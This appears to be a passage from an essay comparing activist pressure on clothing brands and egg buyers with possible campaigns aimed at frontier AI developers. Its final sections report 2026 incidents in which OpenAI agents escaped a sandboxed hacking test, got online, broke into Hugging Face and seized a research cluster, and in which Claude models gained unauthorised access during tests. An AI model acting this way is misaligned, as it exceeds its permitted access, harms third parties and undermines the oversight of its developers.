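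These findings conflict with Locke's less than they seem to, because pressure on brands can work even if the inspections that companies set up in response don't. The Indonesian study measures what happened when activists put pressure on brands, while Locke measured what happened when brands inspected their suppliers. The Indonesian data cover 1990 to 1996, Nike launched the first of its regular inspections in 1997, and the M-Audits came later still, so these inspections can't have caused the wage increases.

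### Russell Athletic and the university licences

American universities sell clothing companies licences to print university names and logos on sweatshirts. Many require the companies to follow a code of conduct and can cancel the licence of a company that breaks it. Student groups, led by United Students Against Sweatshops, used this as leverage against Russell Athletic, a subsidiary of Fruit of the Loom.

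The Worker Rights Consortium's *Factory* (2009) summarises the case. The Consortium, which monitors factories for its member universities, began investigating two Russell plants in Choloma, Honduras, in September 2007. It found that Russell had unlawfully dismissed workers for forming unions, and the company agreed to offer 145 of them their jobs back, with about $150,000 in back pay. In October 2008, days after pay talks with the union at one of the plants broke down, Russell announced that it would close that plant, eliminating about 1,200 jobs. The Consortium concluded that hostility to the union was a significant part of the motive.

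Russell blamed "economic considerations" for the closure but admitted management mistakes over freedom of association, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Michigan Is the Latest University to End a Licensing Deal*. Michigan was the twelfth university to drop the company. The University of Wisconsin–Madison had ended its business with Russell that February because the closure broke the university's code for licensees. The Los Angeles Times reported that by November nearly 100 colleges had dropped their licences, some of which had brought in more than $1 million in sales.

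On 14 November 2009 Russell agreed to open a new unionised factory, rehire and compensate the 1,200 workers, and stay neutral if workers at its seven other Honduran plants tried to organise. An outside party would settle disputes. A student organiser told the Los Angeles Times that he knew of no earlier case in which anyone had reversed a company's decision. The case for crediting the campaign is strong, because Russell had already closed the plant and no new law or disaster came between the closure and the agreement.

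The company also did much of what it had promised. It opened the factory, Jerzees Nuevo Día, and in 2011 signed a collective agreement there that raised wages by 19.5 percent immediately and another 7 percent the next January, according to the Worker Rights Consortium's *Russell and Union Sign Collective Bargaining Agreement*. Workers formed unions at nearly all of the company's other Honduran plants. But Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Fruit of the Loom accused of union-busting as unionised factories face closure* describes reports in February 2025 that Jerzees Nuevo Día would close. By then Fruit of the Loom had closed or planned to close five of its six factories in Honduras, leaving only one that had no union.

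### The Bangladesh Accord

Campaigners had drafted a binding safety agreement for Bangladeshi clothing factories before the 2013 Rana Plaza collapse made it famous. PVH, which owns Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger, signed after an ABC News story embarrassed it, and the German retailer Tchibo followed. Gap negotiated for months and then refused to make binding commitments, according to Partners for Dignity & Rights' *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2020). In October 2012 Gap chose to monitor its factories itself. The Clean Clothes Campaign, an alliance of labour groups, objected that Gap's plan gave workers no role and didn't commit the company to paying suppliers enough to operate responsibly.

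In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building collapsed and killed more than 1,000 workers. Campaigners pressed first H&M and then its competitors to sign a revised agreement. About 40 brands signed soon after the collapse, and the number later rose to 220. Earlier campaigning had won two signatures, so the disaster clearly accounts for most of the increase. The campaigners contributed by having a text ready and targeting particular companies while the public was still angry.

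The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) dealt with most of the weaknesses of the codes:

- A committee with equal numbers of company and union representatives, and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, appointed a safety inspector who couldn't work for either side.
- The inspector had to publish a report on each factory within about six weeks, along with any plan for repairs.
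- Brands had to make their suppliers carry out the repairs on a fixed schedule, and to stop buying from any that persistently refused.
- Brands also had to negotiate prices that made the repairs affordable, or help pay for them in some other way.
- Either side could take a dispute to binding arbitration and have a court enforce the result.

The fourth of these terms made brands share responsibility for the cost of safer buildings. Under an ordinary code, a brand can demand the improvements and leave the supplier to find the money. Under the Accord, brands also promised to keep up their orders from major suppliers for at least two years if this was commercially viable.

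| | Nike's code | Russell's university licences | Bangladesh Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects? | Mostly Nike's own staff | A monitor that works with universities | An independent safety inspector |
| Who can penalise the brand? | Nobody, under the code itself | Universities, by cancelling licences | Arbitrators, with a court to enforce their award |

By 31 August 2026 the Accord's Bangladesh programme covered 1,759 factories with 2.8 million workers, according to TexTalks' *International Accord reaches 300 brands as Pakistan safety programme expands* (2026). Inspectors had recorded almost 294,000 safety problems, and factories had on average completed 81 percent of the repairs, though hundreds of factories still had outstanding hazards. These are the Accord's own figures, and they don't measure how many accidents it has prevented. The Accord's job is also easier than that of Nike's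 auditors in one respect, because it covers only safety, where Locke found that ordinary codes had achieved the most. Its success is therefore weak evidence that the same design would protect wages or unions.

An agreement like this binds a company only until it expires. Hugo Boss signed the Accord's sister agreement in Pakistan in 2023 but declined to renew it in January 2026, saying it would continue its internal audits. Campaigners pointed to blocked emergency exits and other hazards that inspectors had found at eight factories linked to the brand. The company has since agreed to return in January 2027 (TexTalks, *Hugo Boss to rejoin Pakistan accord in January 2027*, 2026). It attributed the decision to discussions with the Accord, its suppliers and others in the industry, but the inspection reports had given its critics specific evidence to use against it.

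### Were the codes worth having?

According to critics of voluntary monitoring, whose arguments Locke and colleagues summarise, companies adopt codes to protect their reputations and limit their legal liability, and the codes crowd out unions and government inspectors. Gap and Hugo Boss fit this description fairly well, since each offered its own monitoring as an alternative to a binding agreement. A code is also much cheaper than the changes in prices and orders that would let suppliers obey it, so a brand has little reason to offer more if its critics will accept a code.

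Defenders reply that many governments can't enforce their own labour laws, so private inspections fill a gap and can even strengthen public enforcement. Locke, who takes a position between the two, thinks private rules can help if brands also give suppliers practical assistance and local authorities enforce the law. *Steps towards a CSR binding paradigm* (2019), a review of his book, goes further and argues for moving towards binding rules.

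The Indonesian wage gains don't help defenders of codes much, since the gains came before Nike's regular inspections. A better argument for codes is that someone else may later find a way to enforce them. Wisconsin dropped Russell for breaking a code of conduct, but the code was the university's, and the university could cancel the contract.

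## Cage-free egg pledges and how many were kept

Animal-welfare groups asked food companies to pledge to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a certain date. That is much simpler than a clothing brand's code of conduct, which someone has to verify by checking dozens of items in hundreds of factories. Well over two thousand companies made this pledge, and most of their deadlines have now passed. The share that kept it depends heavily on which deadlines one includes.

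### One demand, made everywhere

A hen in a conventional cage has less floor space than a sheet of paper and can't spread her wings. Cage-free hens usually live loose in barns. A company can't easily fudge a cage-free pledge, because it either buys eggs from caged hens or it doesn't.

The Humane League had run cage-free campaigns since the early 2000s. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds the group, dates the breakthrough to around 2015, when the League began to win pledges from major companies. It could then use each new pledge to pressure that company's competitors.

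The concentration of US food retail helped the campaigns. Coefficient Giving's *A Case Study on Corporate Campaigns for Farm Animal Welfare* (2025), which summarises a history by Shane Hamilton of the University of York, reports that the four largest US food retailers have raised their share of the market from 13 to 33 percent since 1990. A campaigner who persuades one chain can therefore affect a huge number of hens. The method works less well in India, where street vendors sell many of the eggs and no single company dominates.

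In 2016 The Humane League founded the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition that now has 84 member groups in 72 countries. If a multinational refuses a request, the coalition can organise protests wherever the company operates. When a member group wins a pledge from one of the company's national branches, other members can use it to argue for a global pledge.

Compassion in World Farming, one of the movement's "good cops", helps companies find cage-free suppliers. Sinergia Animal, another animal-welfare group, plays both good cop and bad cop, offering the same help to some companies and protesting outside the offices of others.

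### How Carrefour agreed

In September 2016 Aaron Ross of The Humane League met executives of Carrefour, one of France's two largest retailers, at its headquarters near Paris. According to Open Philanthropy, Ross told them that if Carrefour refused to go cage-free, the coalition and L214, a French animal-welfare group, would run advertisements and social media campaigns against the company, and protesters in chicken costumes would turn up at its headquarters and shops.

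The meeting ended without a deal because the two sides couldn't agree on a deadline. They kept talking, and a few months later Carrefour pledged to go entirely cage-free in France. L214 mattered because it already had a relationship with Carrefour, and its involvement showed that the Americans could mount a serious campaign in France.

The coalition never had to carry out its threat. Carrefour apparently conceded because of what it expected a campaign to cost, as Johnston's rule would predict. Ross says companies make the overwhelming majority of pledges this way, in negotiations. A Turkish member group needed only some emails and one or two conversations to win its first few pledges. Toridoll, a Japanese restaurant company, ignored the coalition's request for a meeting and started negotiating only after a short campaign.

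Over the following months, the rest of France's top five retailers made pledges too. Open Philanthropy says they didn't want to fall behind a competitor, but they may also have expected Ross to visit them next. The Turkish group then worked with Carrefour's French offices to get a pledge from CarrefourSA, a Turkish supermarket chain. Carrefour's branch in Taiwan became the first supermarket in Asia to make a cage-free pledge.

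This account comes from the campaigners and their funder, so it may overstate the effect of the threat. Carrefour later decided to switch to cage-free quail eggs, which nobody had campaigned for, so it may have been more sympathetic from the start than the first meeting suggested.

### What the campaigns achieved per dollar

Rethink Priorities' *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar* (2019), by Saulius Šimčikas, estimates how much charities achieved per dollar through all corporate campaigns for chickens between 2005 and 2018, including those for chickens raised for meat. The range in the title is his subjective 90 percent confidence interval.

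For eggs, the calculation goes roughly like this:

1. Estimate how many hens supply the companies that made pledges. Lewis Bollard of Open Philanthropy put this at 210 to 270 million in the United States and 100 to 300 million elsewhere.
2. Subtract the hens that would have been cage-free anyway, because of state laws or because the companies already bought some cage-free eggs. This leaves 240 to 390 million.
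3. Multiply by the share of those hens that companies will actually free, which Šimčikas forecast at 48 to 84 percent.
4. Multiply by the number of years for which the pledges make a difference, which he put at 4 to 36.
5. Divide by what the charities spent, including the cost of undercover investigations and research.

The low ends of the first four steps give about 460 million years of hen life, and the high ends give 11.8 billion, or 26 times as many. Šimčikas's final range is narrower because the inputs are unlikely to be all low or all high at once. One of the biggest uncertainties is how many years of cage-free housing a campaign gains. It gains five years if the company would have dropped cages five years later anyway, but it could gain decades if the company would never have dropped them.

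Šimčikas left out the future cost of making companies comply, in effect assuming that advocates would spend little on it, though he admitted that this scenario was unlikely. The coalition has since shifted much of its work to enforcement, which raises the cost but should also free more hens. His estimate is also an average over past campaigns, some of which won over the most willing companies, so spending another dollar today may well achieve less.

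### How many pledges companies kept

The Open Wing Alliance regularly counts how many of the pledges that have come due have been met. The Baja Post's *New Data Shows 89% of Cage-Free Egg Commitments Are Fulfilled* (2024) reports the Alliance's finding that 89% of pledges with deadlines of 2023 or earlier had been met. At that point, 1,199 companies had finished the switch, out of nearly 2,600 pledges. Most of the other pledges were not yet due.

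The next report covered 1,147 companies with deadlines of 2024 or earlier, and the fulfillment rate rose to 92 percent, according to Ethical Marketing News' *New Report*. That excludes over 1,000 pledges due in 2025, about 40 percent of the total. Faunalytics used figures from the tracking site Chicken Watch that include these pledges.

| Date of count | Pledges included | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
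| April 2024 | Cage-free, due by 2023 | 89% |
| July 2025 | Cage-free, due by 2024 | 92% |
| February 2026 | Cage-free, due by 2025 | 64% |
| February 2026 | Better Chicken Commitment, due by 2025 | 6% |

The 64 percent includes all the older pledges, so companies must have kept a much smaller share of those due in 2025. Chicken Watch's newer figure for 2024 deadlines is 93 percent. If companies kept that share of the 1,147 older pledges, and exactly 1,000 pledges were due in 2025, an overall rate of 64 percent means they kept only about 310 of the 1,000. This estimate is approximate because the two counts may not cover the same companies.

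Some of the fall is due to timing. The February 2026 count came only weeks after the 2025 deadlines, while companies with 2024 deadlines had until July 2025 to be included in the 92 percent. The 2025 figure will probably rise as late companies finish. But the companies that chose early deadlines were probably the ones that found the switch easiest, so 92 percent was never a good forecast for the rest, or for AI developers. The Humane League (2026) was still quoting the 92 percent figure in May, three months after the lower one was available.

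### What counts as keeping a pledge

A pledge counts as kept once the company publicly announces that all its eggs are cage-free. Advocacy groups confirm this through the company's own publications, a supplier or an outside audit, so in some cases the only evidence may be the company's own report.

Even a pledge covering "all its eggs" can be met partly with credits, which let a company pay for cage-free production without buying the eggs itself. The Open Wing Alliance (2026) congratulated Lagardère Travel Retail, which runs shops and restaurants in airports and stations, on going 100 percent cage-free worldwide, although credits made up 38 percent of the total in Asia. Credits can still get hens out of cages, but Lagardère's Asian kitchens may be using some eggs from caged hens.

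The fulfillment rate in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* (Sarfas, 2025) also counts companies that met their pledges late. Sarfas wrote that the vast majority of companies with 2024 deadlines had met them on time, but a count made in July 2025 can't show that. When Carley Betts announced the figure on an online forum, a commenter suggested counting only companies that finished by the end of their deadline year. Betts replied that the report came out later than usual because of the coalition's workload, and that an April count would also have shown an improvement on the previous year.

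The same commenter asked whether Betts had considered weighting companies by the number of eggs they use. Each company counts once in the published rate, and Šimčikas noted that some pledges cover a single restaurant or hotel. If small companies comply and a supermarket chain doesn't, the rate can be high even though most of the hens remain caged.

Flock sizes give a rough check on this for the United States. The federal agriculture department's July report (USDA 2026) put the cage-free flock at about 149 million hens, including 22 million organic hens. Bollard estimated that American pledges made before 2019 required 210 to 270 million by 2026. Even if every cage-free hen laid eggs for a company with a pledge, those companies would have only 55 to 71 percent of the hens they needed. The true figure must be lower because some of the eggs go to companies that never made a pledge, though companies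 that have since cut the eggs in their recipes need fewer hens than Bollard assumed.

About 46 percent of US hens are cage-free, up from 6 percent in 2015. Worldwide, the share is 16 percent. The US figure is close to what American egg producers had expected. In a survey that Šimčikas cites, 31 producers predicted on average that 43 percent of US eggs would be cage-free in 2025, although the pledges required 62 to 80 percent.

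### Companies that delayed or withdrew

Many of the broken pledges come from multinationals that switched to cage-free eggs only in rich countries. LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a campaigners' press release, lists ten companies that promised to be cage-free worldwide by 2025 but hadn't confirmed by November 2026 that they were cage-free in Asia. The hotel group IHG reported that 99.2 percent of its US hotels met its pledge, but none of its hotels in Greater China did. Unilever had reached 100 percent cage-free eggs in Europe and North America, but its latest figure for Asia and Oceania was 7 percent.

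A rate that counts only fully kept pledges leaves out the hens these companies did move out of cages. But several of the companies have weakened their pledges. Unilever has said it will end its commitment to go fully cage-free worldwide. Under its September 2026 policy, Kraft Heinz promises cage-free eggs only in North America and Europe. Sodexo, a catering company, has given itself until as late as 2035 in some countries.

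Other companies failed to keep their pledges in the United States, where cage-free eggs are much easier to find. The Humane League's *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (2026) lists Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods among the manufacturers that removed their policies and missed their 2025 deadlines. Hershey and Campbell's had kept their pledges. The supermarket chain Kroger also missed its 2025 deadline, according to Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*.

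Companies that fall behind on their pledges usually blame shortages or high prices, and bird flu has disrupted the egg supply. But none of the 37 US producers in a survey cited by Faunalytics expected a prolonged shortage of cage-free eggs in 2025 or 2026. For supermarkets, customers' unwillingness to pay more may be the harder problem. In one US study, 55 percent of consumers wouldn't pay anything extra for cage-free eggs. A restaurant can include the extra cost in the price of a meal, but a supermarket that stops selling the cheapest eggs may lose shoppers to one that still sells them.

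Supermarkets may also think they can break their pledges without losing many customers. Nearly half the customers of one large US grocery chain said they would definitely or probably shop elsewhere if it broke a cage-free promise. But in another survey, 56 percent of egg buyers didn't know whether their grocery stores had made one.

### The second round of campaigns

Advocates have had to campaign again to enforce promises they had already won. Ahold Delhaize, the fourth-largest US grocery chain, delayed its 2025 deadline and, after a new campaign, pledged to go cage-free by 2032. Faunalytics counts this as a success. The new pledge is better than no date at all, but so far it is only a second promise, with a deadline seven years later than the first.

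Sinergia Animal's *One Global Promise, Two Standards* (2026) describes a campaign against McCain, a Canadian frozen-food company. McCain reported that it had met its global cage-free target in 2025, but it gave its Brazilian subsidiary, Forno de Minas, until 2030. Sinergia Animal protested in São Paulo, then took its demands to Buenos Aires and, in November 2026, to McCain's headquarters in Toronto. It says 769 McCain employees signed a statement of support. The group wants McCain to publish a plan by the end of the year.

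Campaigners could have spent the money for these campaigns on pressing companies that hadn't pledged anything. In January 2026 the Open Wing Alliance (2026) named nine restaurant companies, including Krispy Kreme and Shake Shack, that had 2025 deadlines and hadn't reported meeting them. If campaigners can pursue only a few of these companies, the others have less reason to fear a campaign.

### The Better Chicken Commitment

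The same groups have had far less success with chickens raised for meat. The Better Chicken Commitment, which dates from 2016, asks companies for five things:

- more space for each bird;
- enriched housing;
- less cruel slaughter;
- slower-growing breeds;
- checks by an outside party.

The coalition had won over 600 pledges on meat chickens by 2024. As of February 2026, companies had kept 6 percent of the Better Chicken pledges due by 2025, with 35 percent kept in Europe and 1 percent in North America. Of the companies with those deadlines, 76 percent hadn't publicly reported any progress. Šimčikas had guessed in 2019 that companies would follow through for 24 percent of the chickens, but he was very unsure and gave a range of 1 to 94 percent.

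Cost alone doesn't explain the gap. Faunalytics cites figures showing that meeting the standard adds 6 to 22 percent to the cost of producing a chicken, while US producers put the extra cost of cage-free eggs at 8 to 19 percent or more. But a company has to meet all five requirements to count as having kept its pledge, and the main obstacle is the breed requirement. Many British companies have given chickens more space but refused to switch to slower-growing breeds, so the low rate leaves out some real improvements. Open Philanthropy cites a coalition report that over 230 million chickens in Europe now meet the standard.

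The whole Dutch chicken industry meets a stricter standard, so the change is possible on a large scale. The Dutch apparently managed it because farmers, processors and shops changed together, whereas an American restaurant chain that makes a pledge by itself has to find suppliers willing to raise different birds for it.

### State laws and other explanations

Ten US states have banned cages for laying hens, restricted the sale of eggs from caged hens, or both. Šimčikas calculated that the laws of four of them (California, Washington, Massachusetts and Oregon) would make about 17.7 percent of US eggs cage-free, if people there eat as many eggs as other Americans. Even without the other six states, that is more than a third of today's cage-free share. Animal advocates also pushed for these laws, so they can claim some credit for the result, but an increase caused by laws isn't evidence that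 threatening companies works.

Elsewhere, the campaigns may have changed less than the size of the pledges suggests. Four of the six largest global pledges in Bollard's data came from German retailers with about half their stores in Germany, where over 90 percent of hens were already cage-free. Nearly 60 percent of hens in Colombia now live outside cages, which Faunalytics attributes largely to cost.

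There is still decent evidence that campaigns won pledges. According to Faunalytics, a 2018 analysis by Founders Pledge, which advises donors, found that many large companies made pledges right after advocates targeted them, and that no pledges followed in periods without campaigns. Some companies announced theirs in joint press releases with advocacy groups. State laws don't easily explain that pattern, although advocates may have picked companies that were already close to agreeing.

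The evidence that pledges led farms to go cage-free is weaker. A study of 44 countries over 13 years found that each additional pledge was associated with a 0.035 percentage point rise in the share of hens kept cage-free, even after controlling for cage-free laws. But companies may be more willing to make pledges in countries where farmers are already getting rid of cages, which would produce the same correlation.

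### How much better off the hens are

Šimčikas's count of the years of chicken life affected doesn't measure how much better those years are. Open Philanthropy cites estimates by the Welfare Footprint Project, which measures how long farm animals spend in pain. By these estimates, moving hens from cages to cage-free aviaries (barns with several levels) reduces their time in "disabling" pain by 64 percent and in milder "hurtful" pain by 57 percent. If they are right, a cage-free hen still spends over a third as much time in disabling pain as a caged one.

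How much a hen gains from going cage-free also depends on the cage she leaves. The European Union has banned the barest cages since 2012 but still allows "enriched" ones, which in Canada provide about 20 percent more space, a nest box and a perch. European companies have kept 70 percent of the cage-free pledges due by 2025, the best rate of any region, but each hen they freed probably gained less than a hen leaving a bare cage in Asia would.

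## How frontier AI developers differ from consumer brands as targets

The success of the cage-free campaigns was the main reason Harris gave in 2023 for trying the same methods on AI developers. His argument is an analogy with three steps:

1. Pressure campaigns have changed companies' conduct in several industries.
2. AI developers are companies too, and they have reputations to protect.
3. Similar pressure should therefore move AI developers.

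For the first step, Harris also drew on his research into other movements. Campaigns probably got Starbucks and other chains to join Fair Trade schemes sooner. Opponents of the death penalty disrupted the supply of lethal injection drugs, and US anti-abortion activists seem to have disrupted abortion services. Only the Starbucks case closely resembles a cage-free pledge. In the other two, activists interfered with supply, which Harris thought was easier than getting a company to change its policies. He suggested the equivalent for AI might be forcing a local pause in some part of development.

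The second step is true, but it doesn't show whether AI developers would lose enough from a campaign to change their minds. Harris didn't claim that they would. He accepted that animal advocacy differs from AI safety and concluded only that such a successful method was worth exploring elsewhere. His argument supports that conclusion, since a campaign can be worth running even if it will probably fail, but it doesn't justify expecting AI developers to give in as often as food companies did.

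Under Johnston's rule, a company concedes when resisting would cost at least as much as conceding. AI developers could be harder targets than consumer brands because conceding costs them more, resisting costs them less, or both.

### Is the cost of conceding unbounded?

Switching to cage-free eggs costs a company a limited amount, but Johnston worried that there might be no limit to what an AI developer could lose if conceding put it slightly behind in a race to build a transformative technology. His example was Google, which had over 90 percent of the web search market and was still alarmed when Microsoft added a chatbot to its rival search engine, Bing. He also pointed to oil companies, which have put up with years of bad publicity, partly because selling oil is worth so much to them.

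An example with invented figures shows where an unbounded cost could come from. Suppose a developer has a revenue run rate of $60 billion a year, or $5 billion a month, and a new model that would raise sales by 20 percent, or $1 billion a month. If campaigners persuade it to delay the release by two months, it forgoes $2 billion rather than its full $10 billion in revenue for that period, because its older models keep selling.

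A food company with the same revenue that spends 1 percent of it, or $600 million, on eggs would pay an extra $90 million a year for cage-free eggs if they cost 15 percent more. The developer's $2 billion loss from the delay is about 22 times that amount, although the developer loses it only once and the food company pays the premium every year. The developer also saves the computing power it would have used to serve the lost sales.

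So far the cost is large but bounded. It gets much worse if customers leave during the delay and don't come back.

| Concession | Cost |
|---|---|
| Cage-free eggs | $90 million a year |
| Two-month delay, and customers wait | $2 billion once |
| Two-month delay, and a tenth of existing revenue moves to a rival for good | $2 billion once, plus $6 billion a year |

In a growing market, the $6 billion would grow too. Johnston's objection therefore depends mostly on whether a developer that falls behind for a few months can catch up.

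Harris replied that campaigners could use the race to their advantage. If a developer can't risk a delay of a few months, a campaign that might cause one is a serious threat. Johnston found this persuasive and wrote less than three weeks later that he was much less certain of his objection.

Their exchange can be put in symbols. Let V be the value to the developer of one month in the race, a the number of months a campaign would cost it, and b the number of months the demand would cost it. The developer concedes if

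aV ≥ bV

which is the same as a ≥ b. V cancels out, so a developer isn't immune to pressure just because the prize is enormous.

But this works only if the campaign delays the developer. If the developer loses only money, say an amount M in sales, it concedes if M ≥ bV, which is very unlikely when V is large. Bad press by itself doesn't obviously slow research. Harris's reply is therefore strongest for campaigns that could make researchers leave or bring in regulators, and for demands where b is small. Publishing a system card on time should take almost no extra work if the company has already done the tests. Johnston said his objection assumed that meaningful safeguards would be expensive.

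Johnston's original worry gained some support in February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to control them (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Part of Anthropic's reasoning concerned what would happen if one developer paused while others carried on. Competition may not have been the only reason, though. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the change by the person who led the work on it, also criticises some of the old requirements for distorting Anthropic's safety efforts.

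### Buyers can't inspect the product

Customers can't tell from using a chatbot whether its developer tested it properly, just as they can't tell from eating an egg how the hen lived. Food campaigners dealt with this by using certifiers, which also let them ask for standards that nobody had worked out yet. When animal groups wanted slower-growing chickens but didn't know which breeds were best, they got companies to promise to use whichever breeds the certifier G.A.P. approved after further research.

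Johnston wanted something similar for AI. A developer would promise to run whatever tests a trusted third party approved, and to publish the results. He didn't want developers to commit to one testing organisation, because they wouldn't want to depend on it forever and campaigners would worry that its standards might slip.

Certifying an AI developer is much harder than certifying a barn, partly because the developer may not know what its own models are doing. In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI noticed AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) posting on an improvised message board and getting unauthorised internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident in July didn't know about the message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Outside experts also depend on the developer for access. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood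 Research, another AI safety organisation, to analyse the resulting break-in, but only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The two organisations later found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

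Campaigners may not need buyers to inspect anything, since King's research on boycotts suggests that executives care more about press coverage than lost sales. Even in animal campaigns, lost sales are hard to demonstrate. A commenter on *Corporate campaigns determining the scale of the ask* wrote that many companies say consumers claim to care but shop as if they don't, and asked for a simple way to prove the companies wrong.

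### Much of the revenue comes from businesses

Animal advocacy campaigns are best known for targeting supermarkets and restaurants, which sell directly to the public. Frontier developers also sell to other companies, whose managers may never hear about a protest.

Johnston responds that animal groups have succeeded most with foodservice providers, the companies that run canteens for universities and hospitals. A provider has relatively few customers, and each contract can be worth millions of dollars, so losing one university hurts it far more than losing one shopper hurts a consumer brand. When Johnston made this argument, Chicken Watch had also counted 586 pledges from food manufacturers and 60 from distributors. Some of these companies sell mainly to other businesses.

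This is good evidence that selling to businesses doesn't protect a company from campaigns. But as Johnston acknowledged, universities and hospitals care about their suppliers partly because their students and clients do. Students who eat in the canteen can complain to the university about the food. Few people know which AI model their insurer uses to process claims, so a campaign against the developer would have to give the insurer some other reason to care. The insurer might worry that an unreliable agent would damage its systems, but it could then ask for a more reliable product without caring about the rest of the developer's safety policy.

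Harris thought that a company with many products might be easier to hurt. His research on anti-abortion campaigns suggested that boycotting everything one company sells could disrupt supply more than boycotting one type of product from every company. If so, Microsoft could be more vulnerable over Bing's chatbot than OpenAI over ChatGPT, because customers could punish Microsoft by avoiding its other products.

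### Few close substitutes

PETA had more success against cosmetics firms than against drug companies because customers could easily switch cosmetics. AI customers can switch too, but only a handful of companies make frontier models, and those companies have similar safety problems. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. A customer who moved to Anthropic in protest would have learned nine days later that Claude models had also gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. That customer could have punished OpenAI by leaving, but would have had trouble finding a frontier developer with a clean record.

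Campaigns may have more leverage through employees. Few people know how to train frontier models, and they can move to a competitor, so a developer probably fears losing staff more than a food company does. In 2026, some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees signed a letter calling for the industry to coordinate on its pace. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI's heads of ethics and safety systems had recently left when the company announced its August pause, as had two other people who had led work on safety or alignment. People leave jobs for many reasons, though, so these departures aren't evidence that staff were punishing OpenAI over safety.

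Developers are also more exposed to regulators than most food companies are. A law on cages affects one of a food company's ingredients, while a law on frontier models could stop a developer from releasing its main product. OpenAI told the White House of its plans to delay a model called Astra without having to, according to a White House official quoted by Axios. A campaign that made strict regulation more likely could therefore threaten a developer's business as well as its reputation.

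This threat is less straightforward than it was in 2023 because the developers now ask for regulation themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that only a law can make every company comply, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). OpenAI wants common standards so that companies that take more time over safety don't lose out to faster competitors. Campaigners can still threaten a developer with a stricter law than the one it wants.

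### Founders who share the campaigners' fears

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of each other on 12 September 2026. This makes them unusual targets, because campaigners can't embarrass a company by revealing a danger that its chief executive already discusses in essays. An executive who takes the danger seriously can also argue that if the company slowed down alone, less careful competitors would win.

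Executives may also agree with campaigners less than it seems. The blog post *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticizes Amodei for asserting at the start, without much argument, that AI will turn out great if everyone does their job. People who want a worldwide halt don't believe that.

On the other hand, a company with a sympathetic executive should be more likely to respond, which is partly why RAN targeted Ford. Greg Colbourn, who commented on Harris's post, thought AI companies should in some ways be easier to persuade than food companies, because the people running them would be protecting their own lives and families. He still doubted that the companies would stop without regulation and international treaties.

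Another commenter, the animal-welfare researcher Ben Stevenson, thought more radical tactics wouldn't help while developers and governments were saying they intended to regulate. Harris replied that people often fail to act on their intentions, and that pressure groups could help make companies follow through. Anthropic's leaders were as worried about AI as anyone in the industry, yet the company withdrew its pause commitment in 2026, which supports Harris's argument.

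### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down voluntarily more than once in 2026. Developers would almost never do this if slowing down exposed them to unlimited losses.

The best-known pause followed the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards turned down. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to communicate with each other and get online. They then broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to pass the test. Many were stuck on problems no OpenAI model had ever solved. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

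OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the "great cost and delays" of its new security requirements and estimates that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. This percentage is close to the premium on cage-free eggs, but computing power is one of a developer's main expenses, while eggs are one ingredient among many.

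Anthropic then became the second leading developer to reveal a pause, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). It had already frozen changes to its training environments in April, after automated checks started finding problems faster than its staff could fix them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features.

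| When | Developer | What it paused | How long | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Changes to its training environments | About a month | Faults it found itself |
| July–August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models for release | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | The Hugging Face break-in and signs of Astra's hacking ability |
| August | Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Unauthorised access during outside tests |
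| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | Until 1 October | A research model got onto the internet |
| November | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

These pauses count against the strongest version of Johnston's premise. Developers can evidently survive a delay of several weeks, and Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI accepted one in September even though it says the pause hurt its competitive position. But the pauses were partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that OpenAI continued smaller-scale training in August, and *Anthropic has some alignment problems* points out that neither company came close to the kind of pause PauseAI wants. The two companies also slowed at roughly the same time that summer, so neither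 gave the other much of a lead. A developer that paused alone for six months might still lose an enormous amount.

The pauses are much weaker evidence that campaigns can make developers slow down. The incidents changed both sides of Johnston's rule. Carrying on became riskier because OpenAI's agents had taken administrator control of one of its own research clusters and officials were starting to investigate. OpenAI also had less to lose by pausing, since it needed to secure its systems anyway. Campaigners can't create that kind of pressure with a petition, but they can have a demand ready for when an incident creates it.

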